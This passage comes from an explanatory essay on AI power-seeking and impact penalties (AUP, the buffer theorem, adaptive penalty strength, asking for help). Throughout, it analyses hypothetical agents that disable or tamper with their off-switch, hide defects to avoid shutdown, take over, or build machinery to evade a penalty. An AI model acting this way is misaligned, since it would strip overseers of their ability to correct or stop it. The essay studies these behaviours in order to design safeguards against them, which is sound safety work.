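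The remainder would also have to be used in ways that are good for people. An agent might care that some humans exist and keep a few thousand of them in conditions they would hate. Even if it treated people generously, it might not leave them in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a permanent loss of influence over civilisation's future as a catastrophe, and notes that this could happen while people survive and prosper. A small share of the sunlight would keep people from starving but would not restore their ability to overrule the agent.

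An agent that spares people gives up a little sunlight, and it may also leave them able to stop it if they keep their laboratories, power stations and armies. The agent may lose far more from being stopped than from having less sunlight, so any argument that it would lose little by sparing humanity has to account for this risk.

### Rivalry over the off-switch

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential 2014 book on superintelligence, gave both reasons for conflict in a passage quoted in Dmitri Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*. He wrote that people "might constitute potential threats" to an AI and are certainly physical resources. Abundance eases the conflict over resources but doesn't make people any less of a threat to the AI.

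Suppose the paperclip agent discounts each step by γ = .99, and on 1% of steps people want to switch it off for good, using an off-switch that always works. By the earlier formula for shutdown risk, the agent then keeps only about half of its value. To keep 99% of its value, it would have to cut that risk about a hundredfold.

An agent could make itself a hundred times less likely to be switched off by giving people less reason to use the switch. If its products are good and its behaviour is predictable, people may want to switch it off only a hundredth as often. The switch still works as well as before, so they have lost nothing. The agent could also tamper with the switch until it works only about one time in a hundred. This improves the agent's prospects by the same amount, but people lose nearly all their power to stop it.

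Deception is an intermediate case. An agent that hides its defects can leave the switch working but make people want to use it less often. They no longer know when they should use it, so they lose much of its benefit.

Suppose this agent has 200 units of steel on the hyperbolic curve with k = 1, and earns the resulting utility at every step while it is running. Its expected utility, as a fraction of the maximum, is then about .995 × .5, or .50. Unlimited steel would add less than .003, whereas disabling the switch would add almost .5. The agent can therefore have a strong reason to take power from people even when F/(F + k) is close to 1.

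Whether an agent's safety reduces people's power depends on whether the agent and people want different things. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one can then be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that people would never want to stop loses nothing by leaving them a working off switch, but one with a goal they would reject can become safe only by making them unable to act or keeping them uninformed.

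This seems to be a better argument for Turner's conclusion than the scarcity of materials. Once ordinary precautions have dealt with accidents, most of the remaining danger comes from people. Removing that danger takes power from them directly, even if the agent only has to cut a wire.

### Power in games with several players

The formal definition of power describes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended it to games where several players act at once. Each player knows its own goal but may be unsure of the others'. A player's power is the most it could expect to get if everyone else's strategy stayed fixed, averaged over the goals the player might have.

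Suppose two factories play rock-paper-scissors for ten tonnes of steel and split it equally if they draw. If both always play rock, each gets five tonnes. But either could get all ten by switching to paper while the other kept playing rock, so each has a power of 10, and their total power is 20. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than five tonnes whatever it plays, so their total power is 10.

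This pattern holds in every *constant-sum* game, where the players' rewards add up to the same number c however they play. Stavrianos proved that total power in such a game is at least c, because each player's best reply earns at least as much as its actual strategy, and the actual rewards add up to c. Total power equals c exactly when the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Any excess over c comes from mistakes that other players could exploit.

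When such a game moves from one equilibrium to another, one player's gain in power must be matched by a loss for others, but this isn't true away from equilibrium. For example, two chess beginners both have the power to win because each could exploit the other's blunders, and they lose that extra power as they improve. Turner, who had at first expected total power to be constant throughout, described the underlying idea as one person's gain becoming a loss for others "after 'some point'". In the steel example, a natural candidate for that point is F, because an agent can draw on supplies nobody else is using until it reaches F, after which every further unit belongs to someone.

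The theorem applies to players who are completely opposed and meet only once. An AI company and the town around it are rarely in that position, since the company's factory can pay wages and leave both better off. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, places games on a range from constant-sum games to games in which everyone receives the same payoff. The proof that power is scarce covers only constant-sum games, and the idea that scarcity increases steadily as the players' goals diverge is a hypothesis.

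Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied the middle of this range experimentally. One agent, standing in for a human, first learned to act alone on a small grid. A second agent, standing in for an AI, then learned the best response to the human's behaviour, which was now fixed. Harris drew many pairs of random goals for the two agents and calculated how much power each had in each arrangement on the grid.

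When the two agents always had the same goal, the human had the most power with the AI in the centre, where the AI had the most options. When their goals were unrelated, the human had more power with the AI in a corner. Harris concluded that, on average, agents compete over useful positions even when their final goals don't conflict, at least in the settings studied.

Nothing on the grid was scarce at this stage, since both agents could stand in the same cell. They competed because each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so the AI could spoil an arrangement the human wanted by moving. When Harris forbade the agents to share a cell, far-sighted agents came into greater conflict over positions, while short-sighted agents became more aligned.

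The experiments support the idea that unrelated goals can produce rivalry without a shortage of materials, but they are less useful for judging how common that rivalry would be. A random goal on this grid weights the other agent's position as heavily as the agent's own, whereas a factory agent may not care where most people are. The simulated human also cannot adapt to the AI, bargain with it or switch it off.

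### From useful power to power that an agent pursues

None of these models shows that a real AI system will try to take anything. The theorem that most reward functions favour staying switched on comes closest, but it concerns keeping options open rather than taking resources. Turner and colleagues conjectured the further step, that a very patient optimal agent would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around it. Turner's thesis adds the result that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of possible settings that lead a decision-maker to seek it.

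Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about dangerous AI often run together:

- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the law. Likewise, another 79 units of steel may bring the factory agent to .99, but whether it takes them depends on everything else it values. If its utility function includes everything it values, then the function already counts harm to people, which lowers the gain from taking the steel. If the function describes only the paperclip task, the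 gain on the curve doesn't predict what the agent will do.

Another problem is that "most" in Turner and colleagues' theorem refers to a count of relabelled goals. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about any particular agent from this count, since developers don't assign goals by shuffling labels. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

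Thorstad also shows how easily the number of options can change. In the theorem's usual application, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so it offers few options. Suppose the designers replace it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing but count sheep. The agent still can't leave, but by the same theorem most goals now favour going to Dreamland. It is much more plausible that the number of available states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will value than that developers could make AI systems safe by adding enough harmless states. If the number is a poor guide, the original prediction about shutdown is weaker too.

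Keeping options open might not require taking power from people. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also compatible with kindness, since an agent that wants to help people can help them more if it has more power.

The two sides disagree about how much weight to give to an AI's moral understanding. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that people no longer have to give an AI such a goal as a bare formula. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it had the power to act. Turner answers a similar argument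 in the thesis by saying that an AI may know what people want and still not do it, if its own objective is different.

Thorstad's objections are strong against attempts to predict the behaviour of future AI systems by counting possible goals. They have less force against the calculations with F and k, which show what an agent that maximises one particular goal would gain by taking people's resources. Impact penalties are a precaution against having built such an agent by mistake, so they can be worthwhile even if most AI systems are nothing like it.

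### How strong the temptation is

How attractive power is to an agent that does maximise expected utility depends on what the agent wants and what it already has. Tarsney compares two positions in a world with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Neither position is more powerful for every goal. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an outcome it likes with probability 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is happy with just one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second.

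An agent that is easy to please therefore benefits more from protection against a few bad outcomes, such as shutdown, while an agent that is hard to please wants the means to bring about something rare. Near-absolute power suits both because it lets an agent bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents of this kind unless their prospects without it are already very good or pursuing it has very large downsides.

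The hyperbolic curve shows how much those conditions matter. Let k be 1 and suppose that other people hold 1,000 units. The agent can either live on F or try to take everything, and if it tries and fails it ends up with nothing:

| F | Utility if it lives on F | Highest chance of failure it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | .667 | 33% |
| 20 | .952 | 4.7% |
| 200 | .995 | 0.4% |

An agent with plenty to lose has to be almost certain of success before it tries to take other people's resources. Abundance therefore protects people, but only while they can make an attempt risky. If the agent could take everything with no chance of failure and no other downside, it would do so at every level of F.

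Tarsney similarly argues that the general usefulness of power is a fairly good guide to an AI system's behaviour if the system has a good chance of near-absolute power. It predicts relatively little if the system is one of many strong parties, none of which can hope for that much power, because seeking power is then dangerous and rules out other things the system may want.

The threat of shutdown can undo most of the protection that abundance gives. Suppose the agent with 200 units expects to keep only half of its value because people may switch it off, and that taking over would end this danger. Its expected value without a takeover attempt falls from .995 to about .5, so it would accept a chance of failure of up to about 50%, compared with 0.4% when its future was secure.

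## How strong to make the impact penalty

An impact penalty keeps an agent from taking over only if it outweighs what the agent would gain. If the penalty is too heavy, doing nothing scores best and the agent is useless. The penalty strength λ sets this balance, but the AUP formula doesn't specify how to choose it. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2020) worked out when a safe range of λ values exists and how designers could find it without causing a catastrophe.

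### A cap or a price

Suppose an agent chooses among complete plans, each with a utility u and an impact I. Turner compares two ways of restraining it. Under a *cap*, the agent picks the highest-utility plan with impact at most B. Under a *penalty*, it picks the plan that maximizes u − I/B.

B is the impact allowance, the inverse of λ. Under a cap, B is a total amount of impact. Under a penalty, it is the most impact the agent will accept for one more unit of utility. For a reinforcement learning agent, u is the discounted reward and I is the discounted sum of the penalties before multiplying by λ, both taken over the whole plan.

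Under either rule, an agent does nothing if B is small enough, and maximises utility as if it were unrestrained if B is large enough. The important questions are which plans it chooses at values of B in between, and how far apart those plans are on the scale.

Take two plans, the second of which has more utility (u′) and more impact (I′). Under the penalty, the second plan scores higher when u′ − I′/B > u − I/B. Rearranging gives the switching rule:

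$$B > \frac{I' - I}{u' - u}$$

The better plan wins once the allowance exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility.

Turner illustrates the rule with odd jobs, where money is the utility and time is the impact. Mowing a lawn earns \$20 in one hour, and a newspaper route earns \$45 in four. Someone who values an hour at \$10 should choose mowing, even though the route pays \$11.25 an hour. Compared with mowing, the route earns only \$25 more for three more hours, or \$8.33 an hour.

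The newspaper route was a better deal before the lawn was an option. Turner's "deals get worse over time" theorem proves that this always happens. Once an agent has switched to a better plan, any plan that is better still requires more impact per unit of extra utility than it did from the agent's old position. So as B rises, each switch requires more impact per unit of extra utility than the one before.

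The theorem holds for any list of plans because plans that would break the pattern of diminishing returns never score highest under a penalty. It therefore isn't evidence that the world has diminishing returns.

### Four plans

Suppose the paperclip agent has four plans, and the impact measure rates takeover as far more impactful than the other three (whether own-reward AUP can do that is a separate question).

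| Plan | Utility | Impact | Wins under a cap from | Wins under a penalty from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Be helpful | .5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Be very helpful and secure | .9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Take over | .99 | 30 | 30 | 300 |

The last column comes from the switching rule. Being helpful beats doing nothing once B passes 1/.5 = 2. Being very helpful adds 2 more units of impact and .4 more utility, so it beats being helpful once B passes 2/.4 = 5. Takeover adds another 27 units of impact but only .09 utility, so it doesn't become the best plan until B passes 27/.09 = 300. At B = 10, the four plans score 0, .4, .6 and −2.01.

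The diminishing returns show in how high B must be before takeover is worth it. For an agent that would otherwise do nothing, the threshold is about 30. It is 59 for an agent that could be helpful instead, and 300 for one that could be very helpful and secure. Giving the agent another harmless plan can therefore raise the threshold but never lower it.

The AI takes over at 10 times the allowance that the very helpful plan needs under a cap, and at 60 times under a penalty, where any λ between 1/300 and 1/5 gives the very helpful plan. The two allowances are in different units, but the ratios are comparable, and they show how far the designers can overshoot the allowance the plan needs before the AI takes over.

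The gap between the value of B at which a reasonable plan becomes preferable and the value at which takeover does is entirely due to diminishing returns. Suppose the only plans are doing nothing, a reasonable plan with utility .1 and impact 3, and a takeover with utility 1 and impact 30. Takeover has ten times the impact and ten times the utility, so returns don't diminish. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once B exceeds 3/.1 = 30, and takeover beats the reasonable plan once B exceeds 27/.9 = 30, so there is no gap. A cap on impact would still leave a tenfold gap, because it would permit the reasonable plan at 3 but takeover only at 30.

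With one reasonable plan and one takeover, the penalty gives the wider gap only if the reasonable plan achieves at least slightly more than half of what takeover would. When takeover has ten times the impact, the break-even point is 10/19, or about 53%. Turner describes an agent that reaches .9 by harmless means, which is well above this point.

The penalty is worse than useless if the reasonable plan's utility is too low. If that utility were .09 instead of .1, the plan would beat doing nothing only when B is above 33, but takeover beats doing nothing from 30. The agent would then never choose the reasonable plan, and slowly raising its allowance B would move it directly from doing nothing to takeover.

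This is an instance of a general weakness of adding up objectives with fixed weights. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, study agents with several objectives, such as a submarine that must find valuable treasure quickly. When the curve of best compromises bends inward, no weighted sum can reach the compromises in the middle, but a cap can. Turner proved the matching result for impact: every plan that is optimal at some allowance under a penalty is also optimal at some allowance under a cap, but not the other way round.

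Skipping a plan is sometimes an advantage. Suppose the original four plans are joined by a wasteful one with utility .901 and impact 29. An agent under a cap of 29 would choose it, because a cap doesn't penalize impact up to the limit. An agent under a penalty never would, because the plan adds 26 units of impact for a utility gain of only .001.

### How much curvature the penalty needs

The four plans have made-up numbers, but the same calculation works for the returns curves. Suppose impact is simply the amount of resources, r, that the agent acquires. Under a penalty the agent keeps acquiring until one more unit of resources adds only 1/B to its utility. On the hyperbolic curve, r/(r + k), that happens when B = k/(1 − u)². Here are the allowances at which the agent reaches each level, in units of k:

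| Returns curve | B for .5 | B for .9 | B for .99 | Gap between .9 and .99, penalty | Same gap, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| Exponential | 2 | 10 | 100 | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| Quadratic up to a cap | 0.71 | 1.58 | 5 | 3.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Linear up to a cap | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 1.1-fold |

A penalty magnifies whatever curvature the goal has, so Turner's proposal can work even where the claim about .9 and .99 is weak. The claim fails on the quadratic curve, for example, but the penalty still puts a threefold gap between .9 and .99. The penalty works as long as each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the last.

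The exception is the linear curve, which describes the standard paperclip maximiser. This agent does nothing when B is below k and takes everything there is when B is above k. No penalty strength makes it produce a moderate number of paperclips, but a cap would.

### The buffer theorem

In practice, designers won't have a list of every plan and its impact. Turner showed that four numbers are enough to guarantee a safe range, as long as utility lies between 0 and 1:

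- the lowest utility that would satisfy the designers, u_low
- the utility of the best plan they count as satisfactory, u_high
- the highest impact of any satisfactory plan, I_sat, ignoring plans that another plan beats on utility without having more impact
- the lowest impact of any catastrophic plan, I_cat

The first step is to find an allowance at which the agent must be doing a satisfactory job. The best satisfactory plan offers at least u_high − u_low more utility than any unsatisfactory plan below it, and costs at most I_sat more impact. By the switching rule, it beats all of those plans once B exceeds

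$$B_{\text{sat}} = \frac{I_{\text{sat}}}{u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}}}$$

The second step is to find an allowance below which no catastrophe can win. To be chosen, a catastrophic plan has to beat the satisfactory ones. It costs at least I_cat − I_sat more impact than they do, and since utility stops at 1, it offers at most 1 − u_low more utility. It therefore cannot win before

$$B_{\text{cat}} = \frac{I_{\text{cat}} - I_{\text{sat}}}{1 - u_{\text{low}}}$$

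The buffer is the relative gap, B_cat/B_sat − 1, between the allowance at which the agent becomes satisfactory (B_sat) and the allowance at which a catastrophe becomes possible (B_cat). With a buffer of 1, a catastrophe becomes possible only once the allowance reaches twice B_sat.

Turner also gives a simpler, weaker version that compares catastrophes with doing nothing. A catastrophe gains at most 1 unit of utility over doing nothing, so it can't score higher than doing nothing until B reaches I_cat.

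In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by .3 in utility. The simple version gives a ratio of 10 × .3 = 3. Turner's post defines the buffer as the ratio minus 1, so the buffer is 2. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of .4, the refined version gives a ratio of 9 × .3/.6 = 4.5. Turner calls this "4.5-buffering", but by the post's definition the buffer is 3.5. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, and Turner subtracts the 1 correctly in a later exercise.

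The estimate of the impact ratio matters much more. If catastrophes in this example had only three times the impact of reasonable plans, the refined version would give 2 × .3/.6 = 1, and there would be no buffer. Turner accepts that designers will have to estimate such ratios informally. With the theorem, they know which quantities to estimate and don't have to rely on a feeling that the penalty is probably severe enough.

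The guarantee is also conservative. For the four plans above, if the designers are satisfied with anything from .5 to .9, B_sat is 3/.4 = 7.5 and B_cat is 27/.5 = 54, a ratio of 7.2. The first satisfactory plan actually wins from 2 and takeover only from 300, a ratio of 150. The guaranteed ratio is much smaller because the theorem also covers plans that nobody has thought of, including a catastrophe with an impact of 30 and a perfect utility of 1.

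The theorem needs a range of satisfactory utilities because bounds for individual plans turned out to be useless. Turner first tried to bound when each plan would appear by comparing it with the next-best plan. But if a computer stores utilities as 32-bit numbers, two plans may differ by as little as a ten-millionth, and the agent might not pick the better one until the allowance is ten million times that plan's impact. Designers don't care which of two nearly identical plans the agent picks, so the theorem covers only when it will pick something good enough.

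### Plans with enormous utility

Donald Hobson objected in a comment on the post that an AI might find a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Such a plan probably involves taking over the universe, and it would beat doing nothing at any allowance above 10⁻⁹⁵⁰. Hobson concluded that a cap is better than a penalty.

Turner replied that utility lies between 0 and 1, so no such plan exists, and that if the theorem's conditions hold then the agent is safe. Turner also conceded a point to caps. Under a cap, the buffer depends only on how much more impact the first catastrophe has than the first reasonable plan, and utility doesn't come into it. (Turner mentioned good theoretical reasons for avoiding caps, beyond the difficulty of computing them, but didn't give them in the reply.)

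The reply is correct, but limiting utility isn't enough by itself. Suppose the designers divide all the utilities of Hobson's agent by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so that takeover is worth exactly 1. An ordinary plan that was worth 1 is now worth 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If that plan has an impact of 1, it needs an allowance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to beat doing nothing, while takeover needs only 10⁵⁰. So as the allowance increases, takeover still beats doing nothing before the ordinary plan does, just as it did before the rescaling.

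Anyone applying the theorem here would have seen that there would be no buffer, because the range of satisfactory utilities would be at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ wide, making B_sat astronomically large. The penalty needs a goal whose upper limit ordinary plans can get reasonably close to, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein asked for in 2017. If the designers can't give the agent such a goal, Hobson is right to prefer a cap.

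### Loosening slowly

Even with a buffer, the designers don't know where on the scale the safe range lies. They could start with a very strict penalty and relax it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein thought this didn't seem especially safe for their own penalty. The designers might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then jump over the safe range into the dangerous one on the next step.

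A buffer keeps the designers from jumping over the safe range if they raise the allowance, B, in steps that are small in proportion to its current size. Suppose the buffer is 1, so that B_cat is at least 2 × B_sat, and the designers double B each time. If B is still below B_sat, doubling it gives less than 2 × B_sat, and so less than B_cat. This holds however long they have been waiting for the agent to act.

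Designers still need a safe starting value for the allowance, B. In Turner's puzzle, a team has proved that its buffer is 1 and plans to start at B = 1. This is unsafe because the buffer is only a ratio, and an allowance of 1 in the team's units might already be enough for a catastrophe.

Turner suggests starting B at the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. This works because utility can't exceed 1, so a penalized agent never accepts a total impact greater than B, and its first useful act can have no more impact than making one paperclip. If the safe range begins a million times higher, raising B by one paperclip's worth at a time takes a million steps, while doubling it takes 20.

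The designers also have to know when to stop raising the allowance, B. In the four-plan example, the agent behaves identically at every allowance between 5 and 300. If the designers raised B from 6 to 299 in the hope of better results, they would see no change and might conclude that raising it further was harmless, but the next increase would lead to takeover. A large buffer produces a long stretch of good behaviour, which doesn't show where the buffer ends.

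The list of plans also has to stay the same while the designers adjust B. An agent that becomes more capable during that time may discover a takeover with an impact of 6 rather than 30. If that takeover has a utility of .99, the agent would choose it once B passed 3/.09, or about 33, instead of 300. An allowance of 100 that used to be safe would then be catastrophic. So the designers would have to estimate I_cat for the most capable agent they expect to run, or go back to a strict penalty after every improvement.

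The buffer theorem doesn't address Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry that low impact might be incompatible with doing anything useful. If an AI visibly accomplishes something, people report and discuss it, and the news might change economic policy or the course of AI development. Their measure compares the world with one where the AI never ran, so all of this counts as impact. Every useful plan might then have a large impact, leaving no safe value of the penalty that still allows useful plans. In Turner's terms, I_sat would be close to I_cat and the buffer would disappear. AUP is less exposed to this problem because it counts only changes in what the agent can do, but a famous and trusted AI can do more than an obscure one.

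### Adjusting the penalty from observed harms

The procedure described so far fixes λ before the agent starts work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts λ up or down as the agent works, depending on how much harm the agent does.

Overman and Bayati's method extends AUP. At each step, the agent gives each possible action a utility score. One of these actions is a *baseline*, a cautious default such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, also scores every action. An action's penalty is the sum of how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the baseline. The agent then takes the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty. They leave out AUP's scaling term because λ itself will adjust.

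After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \tau)$$

Here τ is the average rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose both are 0.1. A fully harmful action raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions cancel out one harmful action, so λ settles where about one action in ten does harm.

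Overman and Bayati proved that after t + 1 steps the average loss is at most

$$\tau + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The second term shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the average loss doesn't exceed the target. This is true for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. The proof assumes that the baseline never does harm, that every other action has some penalty, and that the system sees the true loss after each step. If reports of harm arrive late, by up to D steps, the bound grows only by D/(t + 1). Random errors in the reports also average out, but a systematic bias doesn't.

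The guarantee is weak early on. If λ̄ is 1, λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the target is 5%, the bound on average loss is 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. Overman and Bayati use a simple case to show why a slow start is unavoidable. The agent can take a harmless action or a harmful one with a utility of 1 and a penalty of 1. Starting from λ = 0, it takes the harmful action eleven times in a row before λ is high enough to stop it.

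### What happened in the tests

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the games. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was whichever action had the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent wasn't penalized for violations it couldn't avoid.

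They ran two games ten times each, for 100 steps, with λ starting at 0:

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

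The violation rates were close to the targets, though in both games they exceeded the strictest one, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. The loss of reward differed greatly between the two games. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target cut violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target cut them by almost three quarters, but the agent kept only 76% of the reward.

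The test gave the method an important advantage. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, and it could do so before the agent acted, so the system always knew of an action with the fewest violations. Such labels would not be available for an agent considering a takeover.

A second experiment compared the method with ordinary AUP at a fixed λ of .2. An agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species of animal, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent did harm whenever it entered an occupied cell. When both methods did harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adjusting agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one earned 62. The adjusting agent's rate of harm also varied much less between runs.

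Runs from the same starting point show where the difference came from. In summer, the adjusting agent did less harm than the fixed one, 61 against 88. In winter it did almost three times as much, 55 against 19, because it waited less and explored 36 cells instead of 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since each winter step endangers fewer animals. But the method is designed to meet the target rate, not to minimize harm, so the agent acts more boldly when conditions are safer.

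### Harms that cannot be undone

That boldness is a serious problem if the harm is a takeover. Suppose the agent faces the same choice among the four plans at every step. It starts at λ = .1, where it picks the very helpful plan. The target rate is 1% and η is .1, so each harmless step lowers λ by .001. After 97 harmless steps λ has dropped below 1/300, and on the 98th step the agent takes over. The update then raises λ by .099, too late to prevent the takeover.

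One takeover in 98 steps is an average of 1.02%, almost exactly on target, so the guarantee has not failed. But an average is the wrong thing to control when a single failure is final. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they see it as a complement to systems that check individual actions.

If the target were set to zero, λ would never drift down and would rise only after a harm. If it started high enough to prevent takeover, it would stay high enough, but the agent would have learned nothing beyond what its designers built in. If it started too low, the first harm to raise it would be the takeover itself.

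A better option is to let λ adjust to ordinary, repairable harms but never fall below a floor, which can be set using the buffer theorem. For the four plans, the theorem guarantees that no catastrophic plan scores highest when B is below 54, so a floor just above 1/54 rules out takeover however well the agent has behaved. People have to set the floor from estimates made in advance, and it protects them only if the rule that adjusts λ uses the same measure of impact as those estimates.

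There is little reason to expect that a capable agent getting close to a takeover would reliably do minor damage first, causing the rule to raise λ in time. In the four-plan example, the agent goes directly from its most helpful behaviour to takeover, with no minor damage in between.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learning when mistakes can be irreparable. Most guarantees for learning algorithms bound the average error per step, so they allow any number of serious mistakes as long as these become rare. Plaut and colleagues instead look at the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the chances at each step. An agent with a 1% risk per step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 steps. To be safe over a long period, it has to drive its *total* risk towards zero.

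An agent can't do this by trial and error, because an action it has never tried might be wonderful or disastrous. In a model by Plaut and colleagues, it can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in its place. The agent never observes the risks and learns only from the mentor's choices. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

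They also found that asking works if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then ask less and less often, and over a long enough period its chance of avoiding a catastrophe becomes almost as good as the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to irreversible damage that builds up over time, where the aim is again to reduce total rather than average damage.

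For an impact penalty, this would mean that the agent asks people before it carries out a plan unlike those they have already approved, instead of waiting to see whether the plan does harm. The condition about similar situations is the hard part. A paperclip agent might get approval to buy one steel mill, then a second and a third. Each purchase looks much like the last, but one of them gives the agent control of the market. The agent would ask about that one only if its measure of similarity accounted for how much power the agent already had.

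## How to scale the penalty as an agent nears its best possible result

Raising λ increases every penalty by the same factor, so it can't help much if the formula penalizes dangerous gains too little compared with harmless ones. Turner argued in the February 2020 post that AUP's formula has this fault for very capable agents, because the penalty shrinks as the agent nears its best possible result. The post rewrites the penalty in four steps, which give five equations.

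### From other goals to the agent's own

Equation 1 is the AUP reward with a single auxiliary goal:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\left|Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)} \qquad (1)$$

Turner first tries survival as the auxiliary goal, with a reward of 1 at each step while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Nearly everything that makes an agent more powerful also helps it stay on, so its ability to survive is a reasonable measure of its power. Turner thinks the formula penalises all the classic disaster scenarios if it compares acting and then waiting a week with only waiting a week.

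A clever enough agent could evade the penalty. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that watches it and steps in whenever it tries to survive better than it could have before. The agent's attainable survival never rises, so the penalty stays at zero while the agent gathers as much power as it likes for making paperclips.

The first repair is own-reward AUP, with the task reward R as the auxiliary goal. R(s,a) also stays in front as the reward for the task, so from here on only the penalty needs writing out:

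$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)\right|}{Q^*(s,\varnothing)} \qquad (2)$$

The agent can't become more able to make paperclips while its attainable paperclips stay the same, because these are one quantity. (Whether it could get round the penalty by building a second agent is a matter for the objections.)

One objection is that the agent maximises R minus the penalty, and this total could rise sharply while its attainable utility (AU) for R stays the same. Turner answers that a penalty only ever subtracts, so the agent's AU for R is an upper limit on what it can get after penalties. But the agent may expect to get far less than that limit. A boxed superintelligence with an AU of .98 might expect only .2 under a strict penalty, and it could then improve its prospects by up to .78 without its AU rising. Turner noted this gap but didn't consider it serious. It looks more serious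 for agents whose AU starts near the maximum, which are the agents the proposal is for.

### Leaving out today's reward

Equation 2 penalises the agent for doing its job. In the factory with the worn machine, running the machine is worth 17.2 and doing nothing is worth 16.2, so the agent pays a penalty for the one box it makes today. Turner's second repair compares only what the agent can attain from the next step on. Write V_a for the AU it expects to have after action a, and V_∅ for the AU it expects to have after doing nothing:

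$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|V_a - V_\varnothing\right|}{Q^*(s,\varnothing)} \qquad (3)$$

The AU tomorrow is 18 whether the agent runs the machine or stands idle, so today's box is now free. An overhaul brings tomorrow's AU to 20, and the agent still pays for the difference. The penalties under the first few versions are:

| Penalty | Run the machine as it is | Overhaul it |
|---|---|---|
| Equation 2 | .062λ | .111λ |
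| Equation 3 | 0 | .123λ |
| Equation 4 (below) | 0 | 1.11λ |

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that equation 3 is safe only if it is safe for an agent to gain as much reward as it can in a single step. If the factory agent could strip the neighbours' fences for wire and fill today's order within one step, the equation would not penalise it for doing so.

### The penalty that fades

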